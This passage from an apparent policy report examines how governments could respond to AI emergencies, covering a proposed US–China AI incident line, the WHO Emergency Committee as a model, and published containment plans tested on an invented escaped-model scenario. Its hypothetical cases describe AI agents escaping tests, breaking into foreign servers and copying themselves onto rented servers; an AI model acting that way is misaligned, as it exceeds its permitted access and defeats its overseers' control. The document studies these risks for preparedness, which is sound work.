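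That reason suggests that Beijing sometimes withholds contact to show displeasure. It had cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. Some Chinese analysts also object that crisis lines encourage American ships and aircraft to operate close to China by making it safer to do so, as a seat belt might encourage someone to drive too fast.

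Chinese officials have sometimes taken calls or given warnings. General Li Zuocheng took two calls, in October 2020 and January 2021, from his American counterpart, Mark Milley, who wanted to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. In September 2024 Beijing gave Washington some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. In both cases the contact came before anything had gone wrong, so neither side had to accept blame or explain a death.

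If the main problem is that officials lack authority, written notices would help, because a duty officer could acknowledge one without discussing it. But a government that stays silent on purpose will ignore a notice too. The seat-belt objection is weaker for AI accidents, since an escaped agent could come from either country and harm either one. Beijing might still suspect that a safety channel makes the United States more comfortable with continuing to race ahead.

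### From the New York talks to Shenzhen

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI and met in Geneva six months later, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Beijing announced a new AI dialogue after the May 2026 summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping. Washington issued no similar statement at the time, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

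Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that they agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line". Bessent said they would then discuss protocols and try to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this meeting the first AI dialogue, and that it took place within the two countries' trade consultations.

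The White House fact sheet on Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September has three sentences on AI, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to the fact sheet, the two countries are establishing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, will hold the next exchange "by November 2026" and have agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. Beijing's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange in November. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

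According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but the ministry did not adopt it. A shared definition matters more than a shared name. If one side takes "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models and the other takes "AI" to include any automated system, they will disagree about which incidents to report.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and wanted the dialogue to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems". He gave no details of how the channel would operate.

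Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they were or when anyone would negotiate them.

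The promised exchange was apparently a separate meeting. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing for it through the trade consultations. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, a caption in a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Neither government appears to have published a result by December, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it settled.

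### What the announcements leave open

| | 1963 link | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | US–China AI channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Heads of government, through operators on duty | Duty officers | Not named |
| What prompts a message | A leader's decision | Events listed in treaties | "Incidents", not defined |
| Form | Text in the sender's language | Set formats | Not stated |
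| Timing | Prompt delivery, but no deadline for a reply | Deadlines for notices, such as at least 24 hours before some missile launches | Not stated |
| Source of the facts | The government's own agencies | The government's own armed forces | Mostly private developers, with no agreed duty to report |

The problem in the last row may be the hardest to fix. A government knows when it is about to launch a missile, but it may not know when a company's AI agent has broken into a foreign server. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home. China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours since November 2025, though it did not write that rule for AI agents. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch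 Act, which has not passed, would give developers 15 days to report, and even an instant hotline would save little time after a wait that long.

Placing the AI talks inside the trade consultations gives them regular meetings and two senior leaders, Bessent and He. But a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks, as Pelosi's visit interrupted the military talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Beijing objected, but the meeting went ahead. Still, the people who send and receive incident notices should be able to keep working when trade negotiations stop.

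The contacts should also be posts with deputies rather than named individuals. According to KJZZ, Trump had replaced the White House cyber director by the time he returned from Shenzhen. A Chinese duty officer who had only the old director's number would have had no current official to call.

### Analysts' proposals and the record of older lines

Triolo expects one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington research institution, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The history supports Triolo's lower threshold. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents by October, so even if only a small share were Chinese, duty officers would get regular practice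 using the line. Under Chan's threshold, the line might go unused for a year before officers needed it for an emergency such as a hospital shutdown.

A drawback of a low threshold is that each side would regularly learn how the other's models fail. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A short form with an optional technical annex would reduce the problem.

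Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She proposes that both leaders be told quickly of anything affecting nuclear command systems. This proposal resembles the American and Soviet arrangement, in which a notification centre handled routine messages and leaders had their own link. The distinction between accidents and attacks is harder to apply at the start of an incident, when nobody may know which it was. The form should therefore let the sender mark the cause as unknown, and officials should report an event without waiting to classify it.

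In *Before the first AI crisis* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China takes a similar view and proposes joint or parallel exercises, a dialogue on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. The New START notices support this view by showing how regular communication works in practice. A daily test message would be a simple first step. The exercises should also test whether messages reach the leader's desk, because the American end of the 1963 link fell short at that step.

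Samm Sacks of the think tank New America goes further, suggesting in ThePrint that both sides share observations and jointly monitor AI safety incidents. Joint monitoring would require more trust than the older arrangements did. R. David Edelman told Brookings that the two governments talk about AI out of mutual interest, not mutual trust. The 1963 link could work on mutual interest alone because its designers let each side keep its own cipher methods.

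Others doubt that a hotline would help. China-US Focus called an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" because of problems with earlier crisis communications between the two countries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The sceptics are right about phone calls after a confrontation, but their case against a notification centre is weaker. The two countries have never run one with daily traffic, and China has exchanged missile launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement. Russia is a friendlier partner, though, so that agreement is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave towards Washington after a serious accident.

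Chinese experts also criticize their own government. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, points out that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves Washington to shape much of it. If Beijing wants a different trigger or format, it would be easier to propose one now than to object to the first notice it receives.

### A first message

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Californian developer and breaks into a scheduling server at a Chinese port. US officials learn of the break-in and want to tell the Chinese government before Chinese investigators conclude that it was an American attack.

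| Part of the message | What it could contain | Why Washington might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Sent at 06:40 UTC; last observation at 05:55 | Could show how long the company failed to notice |
| Event | An agent from an American company's test entered a port's server | Admits fault and may help people who sue the company |
| Certainty | Logs confirm one server; three others suspected; no independent check yet | Makes the government look unprepared |
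| Cause | No sign that any American agency directed it | The writer may not know about a secret operation |
| Technical details | The server's address, the accounts used and the time of entry | May reveal a software flaw that is still open elsewhere, or what American agencies can see |
| Action | The company stopped the test at 06:10 and is looking for copies | Commits the government to a claim it cannot yet verify |
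| Request | Isolate the server, preserve its logs and report what they show | Beijing may ask for the company's logs in return |
| Next contact | By 08:40, even if there is no news | A missed deadline may look like concealment |

Officials could send most of this within an hour. They would probably argue longest about the technical details, but those details would make the message believable. The same Chinese scholar warned that a malfunctioning AI system could be mistaken for a deliberate attack. A denial alone would do little to prevent that mistake, because an attacker would also deny attacking.

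Suppose Beijing initially thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely. It expects Washington to send a denial after 90% of accidents and after 60% of attacks. On receiving a denial, it should put the chance of an attack at

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

Now suppose the message also identifies the server and the stolen accounts, and Chinese technicians confirm both. Beijing expects Washington to send such a message after half of all accidents but only 5% of attacks, because it would ruin an attacker's operation. The chance of an attack falls to

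(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 9%

So Washington should reveal at least one fact that Beijing can check and that a real attacker would want to hide. The server's address might be enough. Washington could withhold the method of entry until the developer had fixed the flawed software. Beijing would face the same choice if the agent came from a Chinese company, and might find it harder because naming the company could lead to American sanctions.

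The Chinese duty officer should be able to confirm receipt within minutes, even without authority to say anything else. Washington would then know that its message had arrived, even if Beijing was still deciding on its position. The channel would still need authentication, or a forger could send a false confession.

Open-weight models make it less clear which government should report an incident first. If an incident involves a Chinese company's model that someone in Brazil runs on servers rented from an American firm, each of the three governments might wait for another to report it. The simplest rule is that the first government to learn of the incident sends the notice, even if it thinks another is responsible. But a channel between Washington and Beijing would leave Brazil uninformed unless one of them contacted Brazil separately or an international body sent out the alert.

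## The WHO Emergency Committee as a model for an international AI body

A hotline between Washington and Beijing would leave other countries to learn of an AI emergency second-hand. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can warn every government at once about a disease outbreak. Its Director-General declares a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts chosen for that event.

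### From a national report to a global alarm

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 member states. The current text appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A government must assess unusual outbreaks on its territory. If one may be an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. As far as practicable, it must also report evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller, within 24 hours of discovering it. When WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, it asks the government concerned about it, and the government has 24 hours to send an initial reply.

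The deadline for the first report is counted from when officials have assessed the event, so a hesitant government can assess slowly without missing it. An AI treaty could close this gap by counting the deadline from when a developer or a victim first raises a credible alarm.

The Director-General keeps a standing roster of experts, to which every state can name one person. For each event, the Director-General picks committee members with relevant expertise, considers geographical balance and includes at least one expert nominated by an affected state. That state may present its views but cannot ask to postpone the meeting to do so. The committee elects its own chair and advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision, so a divided committee cannot block a declaration.

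The WHO Director-General first seeks the affected government's agreement before declaring an emergency, but if they have not agreed within 48 hours, he can declare one after hearing the committee. Waiting two days would be dangerous in an AI emergency. If the number of copies of an escaped model doubled every six hours, as in the earlier invented example, there would be 256 times as many after 48 hours.

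After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as isolating patients or screening travellers. These recommendations lapse after three months unless he extends them, by up to three months at a time. The emergency itself lasts until he ends it. The mpox emergency declared in July 2022, for example, ran until 11 May 2023, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*. An AI body would need an end date for both its emergencies and its recommendations, and a much shorter one for any advice to shut a model down.

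### The divided committee of January 2020

The Emergency Committee first discussed the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020. By the second day China had reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. On both days the committee advised against declaring an emergency, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus followed its advice. WHO's statement (2020) mentions "divergent views" but gives no count. The chair, Didier Houssin, told reporters that half the members had wanted a declaration, according to Down To Earth's *Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet* (2020).

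Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because they could choose only between a full alarm and none. The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. An AI body would probably face the same difficulty, since early evidence of an escaped model may justify a warning long before it justifies a shutdown.

The committee met again on 30 January. China now had 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly 14 times as many as a week earlier, and 18 other countries had a total of 83. This time the members agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros declared one the same day. According to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020), the committee recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Governments that impose such restrictions must explain them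 to WHO within 48 hours, and WHO can ask them to reconsider but cannot overrule them.

The World Health Assembly, where WHO's members meet, had an independent panel review the response to COVID-19. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel. Inquirer's *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe* reported that the panel concluded in May 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. *Resetting international systems for pandemic preparedness and response*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, adds that the declaration came a full month after WHO first learned of the spread.

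Clark conceded that an earlier declaration might have made no difference, because countries did so little after the actual one. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. The eight-day delay therefore matters less than the weeks that followed. A faster committee would have warned governments sooner, but many of them would probably still have waited.

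### Mpox and the decision without a consensus

In June 2022, eleven committee members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, then called monkeypox, and three supported it. When they met again on 21 July, nine were against and six in favour. Reported cases had risen from 3,040 in 47 countries to more than 16,000 in about 75. Two days later, Tedros declared an emergency anyway. It was the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's endorsement, according to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022).

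At the press conference (WHO, 2022), Tedros said he had acted as a "tie-breaker". Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, said the committee had not reached a consensus, so Tedros had not gone against it. But the committee had split nine to six, which was not a tie, and both explanations made the decision look less independent than it was. The regulations let the Director-General disagree with his advisers, and he could have said that he did. Tedros thought the process showed that the regulations needed sharpening.

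The public learned much more about this disagreement than about the one in 2020. The WHO report (2022) lists each side's arguments without naming who made them. Supporters of a declaration argued that the outbreak met the legal criteria, that cases were rising and that nobody fully understood how the virus was spreading. Opponents pointed out that few patients were severely ill and that cases showed early signs of decline in some countries. They also feared that a declaration would increase the stigma against gay and bisexual men, who had most of the cases.

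An AI body could copy this kind of report, which shows why the experts disagreed without exposing any of them to public attack. It should also publish how many experts took each side, which Tedros revealed only when a journalist asked. The International Health Regulations let members of WHO's Review Committee, which advises on the regulations themselves, attach a dissenting opinion to its reports. Members of the Emergency Committee have no such right under the regulations, although a written dissent would be most useful in an emergency.

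### What the 2024 amendments changed

WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024. That month, Clark and Sirleaf warned in The Independent Panel's *No time to gamble* (2024) that reform was moving too slowly to prevent another pandemic as destructive as Covid-19.

The most visible amendment creates a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies when a disease is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. But in January 2020 the committee had asked for a level below the existing alarm. If its members met today with the same 557 cases, they would still have to choose between the existing alarm and none.

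Other changes were modest. When a government refuses WHO's help with a grave risk, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other countries. The earlier wording was "may". The treaty still defines temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice". Two proposals to delete "non-binding", described in a Pan American Health Organization document (PAHO, 2023), were left out of the final text.

The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. States could opt out by rejecting them in time, and several did, including the United States and Italy. In June 2024 the US State Department had said that the changes maintained "full respect for sovereignty", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. A year later, the Trump administration rejected them as a threat to American sovereignty. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

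Health officials can carry on when a member country leaves, though their work becomes harder. An AI body would have much more trouble if the United States left, because most of the leading developers are based there.

### Ready-made agreements and mandates for AI institutes

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, March 2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that rivalry makes binding international rules on AI almost impossible at present, but that a crisis might briefly make them possible, so governments should prepare agreements beforehand. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down certain greenhouse gases. American officials had drafted a version years before other governments were willing to accept it.

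According to Chatham House, such a draft needs a fixed core of obligations, optional parts that governments can match to the crisis, and an existing way to enforce it. The first requirement is the hardest to meet, because the United States and China would have to settle much of what they now disagree about. Kigali is also weak evidence about speed, since governments negotiated it for years and nobody needed an answer within days.

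The International Health Regulations offer mixed support for the idea of preparing treaties before a crisis. WHO's members had been working on a revision since 1995 but adopted it only in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic. The earlier work and the epidemic both helped produce the agreement, but it came far too late for SARS. Treaties prepared in advance are therefore better suited to the months after an AI crisis than to the crisis itself.

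Chatham House's proposals for national AI safety and security institutes would help sooner. Chatham House wants governments to give the institutes formal crisis roles and secure funding, and to create emergency powers that take effect automatically under preset conditions. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. Their international network could also host rapid-response teams to diagnose incidents and help contain them. But much of the institutes' access depends on developers' goodwill, so if they were given a mandate to respond, they would also need a right to see the evidence.

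A network of technicians might also act faster than any committee. In 2017 the malicious program WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Chatham House's case study. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web address. An AI body would need a way for researchers who are on no government's roster to reach it quickly.

The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, has called for an AI emergency playbook that adapts tools from other kinds of crisis. The proposal separates reliability failures, security or privacy breaches, and deliberate misuse, because each needs a different response. These categories would help an emergency body choose its experts, but the playbook would also need a default response for when the cause is unknown, such as isolating the system while investigators preserve the evidence.

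### A UN coordinator and the failed emergency platform

Other proposals would have the United Nations coordinate the response to an AI emergency. Supporters argue that the UN includes more countries than any alliance and could make extraordinary measures more legitimate. Each government would name an official the UN could reach at any hour. Chatham House suggests a smaller first step, having the UN's office for digital technology write procedures for cross-border AI incidents.

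The UN has already tried to create a more general arrangement. In 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" for shocks that affect many countries and sectors at once, and set out the details in 2023. It would have been a set of agreed procedures rather than a permanent organisation. The Secretary-General could have used them to bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and others, for instance after a pandemic or a major disruption in cyberspace.

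Some governments feared that the platform would encroach on their sovereignty or on the role of the Security Council. Instead of creating it, the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, only asked Guterres to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within its existing powers. He can still call a meeting, but no agreed procedure obliges anyone to attend or share information. Governments that would not accept even such a procedure would be unlikely to let a UN official order a shutdown, so an AI coordinator would have to begin with warnings and advice.

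### Where the analogy with disease fails

A health ministry can send doctors into a hospital, take samples and have a second laboratory test them. WHO depends on governments to do this and to report the results honestly. A government may have no comparable access to an AI developer in its territory, because companies hold most of the information about how their models behave and fail. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach four weeks before it told Australia. Requiring governments to report within 24 hours would not have helped, because the Australian government did not yet know about the breach.

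As with the US–China channel, each member would therefore need a domestic law requiring developers and cloud companies to report. Inspectors would also need the right to examine logs and test the model. Without these, the international committee would mostly see what companies chose to tell their governments and those governments chose to pass on.

The affected state's special role would also cause problems in an AI body. In the health system, that state nominates an expert and gets up to two days of consultation. If the same rule applied to the country where the model was developed, the United States or China would have these advantages in nearly every AI emergency. A country whose hospitals or ports were damaged should have the same rights, and neither country should be able to delay the first warning.

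Neither the committee nor the Director-General can compel anyone to act, and an AI body would probably be just as weak. But it would have fewer people to persuade. Containing a virus requires action by almost every government and millions of individuals, while a few developers and cloud companies could switch off many of the copies of a closed model. This advantage would largely disappear once people could download the model and run it themselves.

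### A small club or every country

The strongest argument for a small club is that its members trust each other. Members of the G7 or of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, already share secrets, so they could discuss a dangerous flaw without first negotiating who may hear about it. A few governments could also rehearse together and decide within hours. Chatham House considers rapid-response teams among allies the most feasible way to start.

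Such a club would leave out China, which has some of the leading developers. Adding China would cover many more of the important models, but members would then share far less intelligence. The choice of members also depends on data centres, because a country with no leading developer may still have large ones where an escaped model could run.

A simple calculation shows how much a club could achieve. Suppose its members shut down a share c of an escaped model's copies at once, while the remaining copies keep doubling every T hours. The total returns to its previous level after

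time gained = T × log₂(1 / (1 − c))

If the copies double every six hours, a club that reaches 80% of them gains about 14 hours, and one that reaches 95% gains about 26. (These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes no copies return to the club's servers.) Even a club with nearly all the world's data centres would gain only about a day, and the other countries would have to shut down the remaining copies in that time. But if a model runs only on its developer's servers, one government may be able to shut it down alone.

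Fairness is another argument for universal membership. After the 2008 financial crisis, institutions dominated by rich countries wrote many of the new rules. Chatham House notes that poorer countries had little influence over those rules, although the crisis had hurt them too. Countries left out of AI decisions might reasonably refuse an instruction to switch off a useful service, especially if companies from the member countries sold the replacement.

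Universal membership would make secrecy harder and slow any decision that needed general agreement. WHO avoids the delay by letting one official decide, but states tolerate this partly because his recommendations do not bind them. If a universal AI body could issue binding orders, its members would probably demand votes or vetoes, which would make it much slower.

The International Health Regulations let states with common interests make their own arrangements, such as faster exchanges of information between neighbours, as long as these are compatible with the treaty. Similarly, every country could join an AI warning system, while the states with the most developers and data centres agree among themselves on faster containment measures. The warning should go out as soon as the smaller group convenes, because waiting for its decision would leave other countries with fewer hours to find copies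 of the AI system on their own servers.

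## Published plans for AI emergencies, tested on one scenario

A warning about an escaped AI model would help only if someone in each country that received it had the authority to act. Since 2024, researchers have published several plans for AI emergencies. Most describe in some detail what a government should be able to do, but leave the decision to "the government" or to unnamed senior officials.

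### Who decides in the plans

In the earliest of these plans, Wasil and colleagues describe a company that uses an AI model to speed up its research until it loses control of the model. They recommend that, within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the US government halt work on the model, secure its weights and bring AI experts together with national security experts. The President and senior security advisers would choose the later steps, which might include nationalising AI development. None of the ten recommendations identifies the official who would order the halt.

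Wasil and colleagues say that a staffer who receives a warning may not know whom to tell, and that a senior official may not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. They want a new office to alert the President and to write plans in advance, with flowcharts and the contact details of officials at AI companies and cloud providers.

The developer would probably have to act before any official did. RAND's July 2025 report, by Somani and colleagues, recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. In September 2025, a report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) called for the British government to have legal powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their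 models in a crisis. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary of the report, gives these powers to "the government" without naming a minister. TIME suggested that other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies might copy the idea.

Gruetzemacher goes furthest on levels of authority. He sorts containment measures into three classes:

- Class 0 measures stay within a single facility, and a developer can often take them alone.
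- Class 1 measures close groups of data centres, cut networks or disable robots.
- Class 2 measures shut down power or production over a wide area, and would probably affect billions of people.

Each harsher step needs approval from a higher level, and Class 2 needs the highest political authority and very strong evidence. The levels aren't tied to named offices, so a government would still have to decide which minister can approve a network cut. Gruetzemacher also suggests that protocols might have to default to Class 2 if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. In most emergencies, holding the last confirmed state would be safer.

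Other plans concentrate on prevention. The playbook that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote for Apollo Research recommends limiting where people use an AI system, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do. Its summary calls for "easy-to-enact emergency response plans" but doesn't describe one. The playbook also includes a useful scale of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls short of a national emergency, "bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. An emergency decision body would mainly be useful for the bounded kind, but on the first evening it might not know which kind it was facing.

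*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese developers should commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a dangerous threshold. It compares these commitments to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. China's emergency system already has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and set four levels of severity, which a company could use to tell officials quickly how bad an incident was.

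The table shows who decides under each plan, then covers the five design rules. "Not in summary" means the rule is missing from the plan's summary or abstract, though it may appear in the full text.

| Plan | Who decides | Members | Dissent | Record | End of authority | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Mentioned: President and advisers, for later steps | Mentioned: AI and security experts | Mentioned: hotline for company staff | Not in summary | Not in summary | Mentioned: lessons from drills |
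| Somani and colleagues | Not in summary | Not in summary | Mentioned: protection for whistleblowers | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary |
| CLTR, as summarised by Gevao | Mentioned: "the government" | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary |
| Stix and colleagues | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary |
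| Zhang and colleagues | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Mentioned: companies assess themselves |
| Gruetzemacher | Mentioned: higher levels for harsher steps | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Specified: when checks confirm the threat is gone | Mentioned: lessons for future responses |

The RAND and CLTR reports both favour incident reporting by companies. A committee would learn from these incident reports what had happened, but a later inquiry would also need to know what the committee did about it. The whistleblower protection likewise helps people inside a company raise an alarm, but it does not help an official who doubts the proposed response.

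### How Britain classifies the risk

A 2026 CLTR paper by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone, which Gruetzemacher cites, examines gaps in how the British government handles loss-of-control risks. Official documents suggest that one gap comes from how the government classifies AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) explained that the National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a medium- to long-term challenge. The technology department keeps its own register of AI risks, which includes loss of control.

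The label matters because British emergency plans follow from the official list of risks. A lead department plans for every risk in the National Security Risk Assessment, according to the UK Government's resilience action plan. The UK Government told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the Cabinet Office has also written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for taking charge and the roles people would play. An AI emergency needs this sort of plan, but the documents don't show whether one exists, and a risk that officials class as chronic could easily lack one.

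Ministers could fix this through the review of the Civil Contingencies Act, on which the UK Government (2026) invited views in July. They could also add a sudden loss of control to the list of acute risks, which would give some department the job of planning for it.

### Twelve capabilities out of thirteen

Besides naming the decider, the government must be able to carry out the decision. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to work out what a government needs without predicting which emergency will come. The paper notes that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the resulting preparations did not fit Covid-19.

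The method starts with a library of just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Scenarios within each class vary on three yes-or-no features, which allow eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has improved itself. This variety is meant to prevent a lopsided list like the one US officials once used for national planning, in which 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism.

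The next step is to list capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. For every scenario, raters ask whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A capability counts as indispensable in a scenario if it applies, has no realistic substitute and is at least partly effective.

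In a pilot, loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities rated. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a single missing capability could make the whole response fail. A simple calculation shows how demanding this would be. Suppose each of the 12 has a 90% chance of working (an invented figure) and that they fail independently. The chance that all of them work is

0.9¹² = 28%

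If only six were essential, the chance would be 53%. A government that had rehearsed one capability would probably have rehearsed others too, so the real chance could be higher than either figure.

The number 12 is uncertain, and it is the highest count for any scenario rather than a typical one. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They call the exercise underpowered and don't hold its results strongly. They warn that a rating is an informed guess where no state has ever acted, and that a different team would have chosen different scenarios. Their method also assumes a generally competent government and does not set triggers.

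In the pilot, bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules for setting priorities. But when the raters counted only measures that could change the course of the crisis, bringing institutions together qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off deployed models. A committee is therefore worth having in most emergencies, but its meetings alone will seldom end one. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments begin by naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, which would require few resources.

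### What the crisis games test

In RAND's "Infinite Potential" games, players try to do the committee's job. Girven reports that RAND had run 52 of these games by autumn 2025, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND has since run "hundreds" of such simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

Each game lasts two hours and needs no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a typical scenario, in which a facilitator plays the national security adviser and the players discuss what the United States should do. China announces a $200 billion project to build human-level AI within a year, and then an American company claims to have built it already and asks the US government for help. Over six runs, players repeatedly wanted a credible way to check such a claim. The scenario in *Infinite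 Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) begins with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. RAND ran it ten times with 119 participants.

The game closest to a loss of control is Smith and colleagues' scenario of a deadly cyberattack on Los Angeles. In its second half, set a week after the attack, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were now spreading worldwide and taking over factories. Players feared further attacks and so favoured more aggressive measures. They wanted to switch off the most dangerous systems, but did not know which ones they were or whether the government could shut them down selectively. They asked for a list of infrastructure to unplug and an estimate of what unplugging it would do to the economy. Many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

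These requests are good evidence of what a committee would want. But the games cover only a small part of the time budget. The players are already in the room, an expert briefs them, and their staff have drafted the options. The game ends with advice to the President, so nobody has to find the company's engineer or confirm that a server has stopped. A harder version could begin with an unannounced phone call on a Friday night and end only when someone playing a cloud company repeated the order back.

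Canada's government has also taken part in an exercise, a full-day discussion in spring 2025 that the think tank CIGI hosted with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which draws on that discussion, urges governments to assess the most difficult scenarios immediately but calls its findings preliminary. The exercise explored possible futures, so it is better evidence of what officials should worry about than of how quickly they could act.

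### Five days with an escaped model

This scenario and its times are invented. At 6 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco, an engineer at a Californian developer finds that one of the company's unreleased models is running on rented servers in Virginia, London and Shanghai. It is 9 p.m. in Washington, 2 a.m. on Saturday in London and 10 a.m. in Shanghai. A thief, an employee or the model itself could have put the copies there. The copies have harmed nobody so far.

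Mengesha and colleagues use a similar case to ask who would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a capable system still depends on a few identifiable machines. Acting is easiest during this period, which falls on a weekend in this scenario.

| Step | Arrangements improvised on the day (hours) | Contacts and draft orders agreed beforehand (hours) |
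|---|---|---|
| Verify | 14 | 14 |
| Convene | 22 | 2 |
| Decide | 24 | 4 |
| Transmit | 6 | 1 |
| Stop the three known copies | 2 | 2 |
| Known copies stopped after | 68 (Monday, 2 p.m.) | 23 (Saturday, 5 p.m.) |
| Search for other copies | 52 | 52 |
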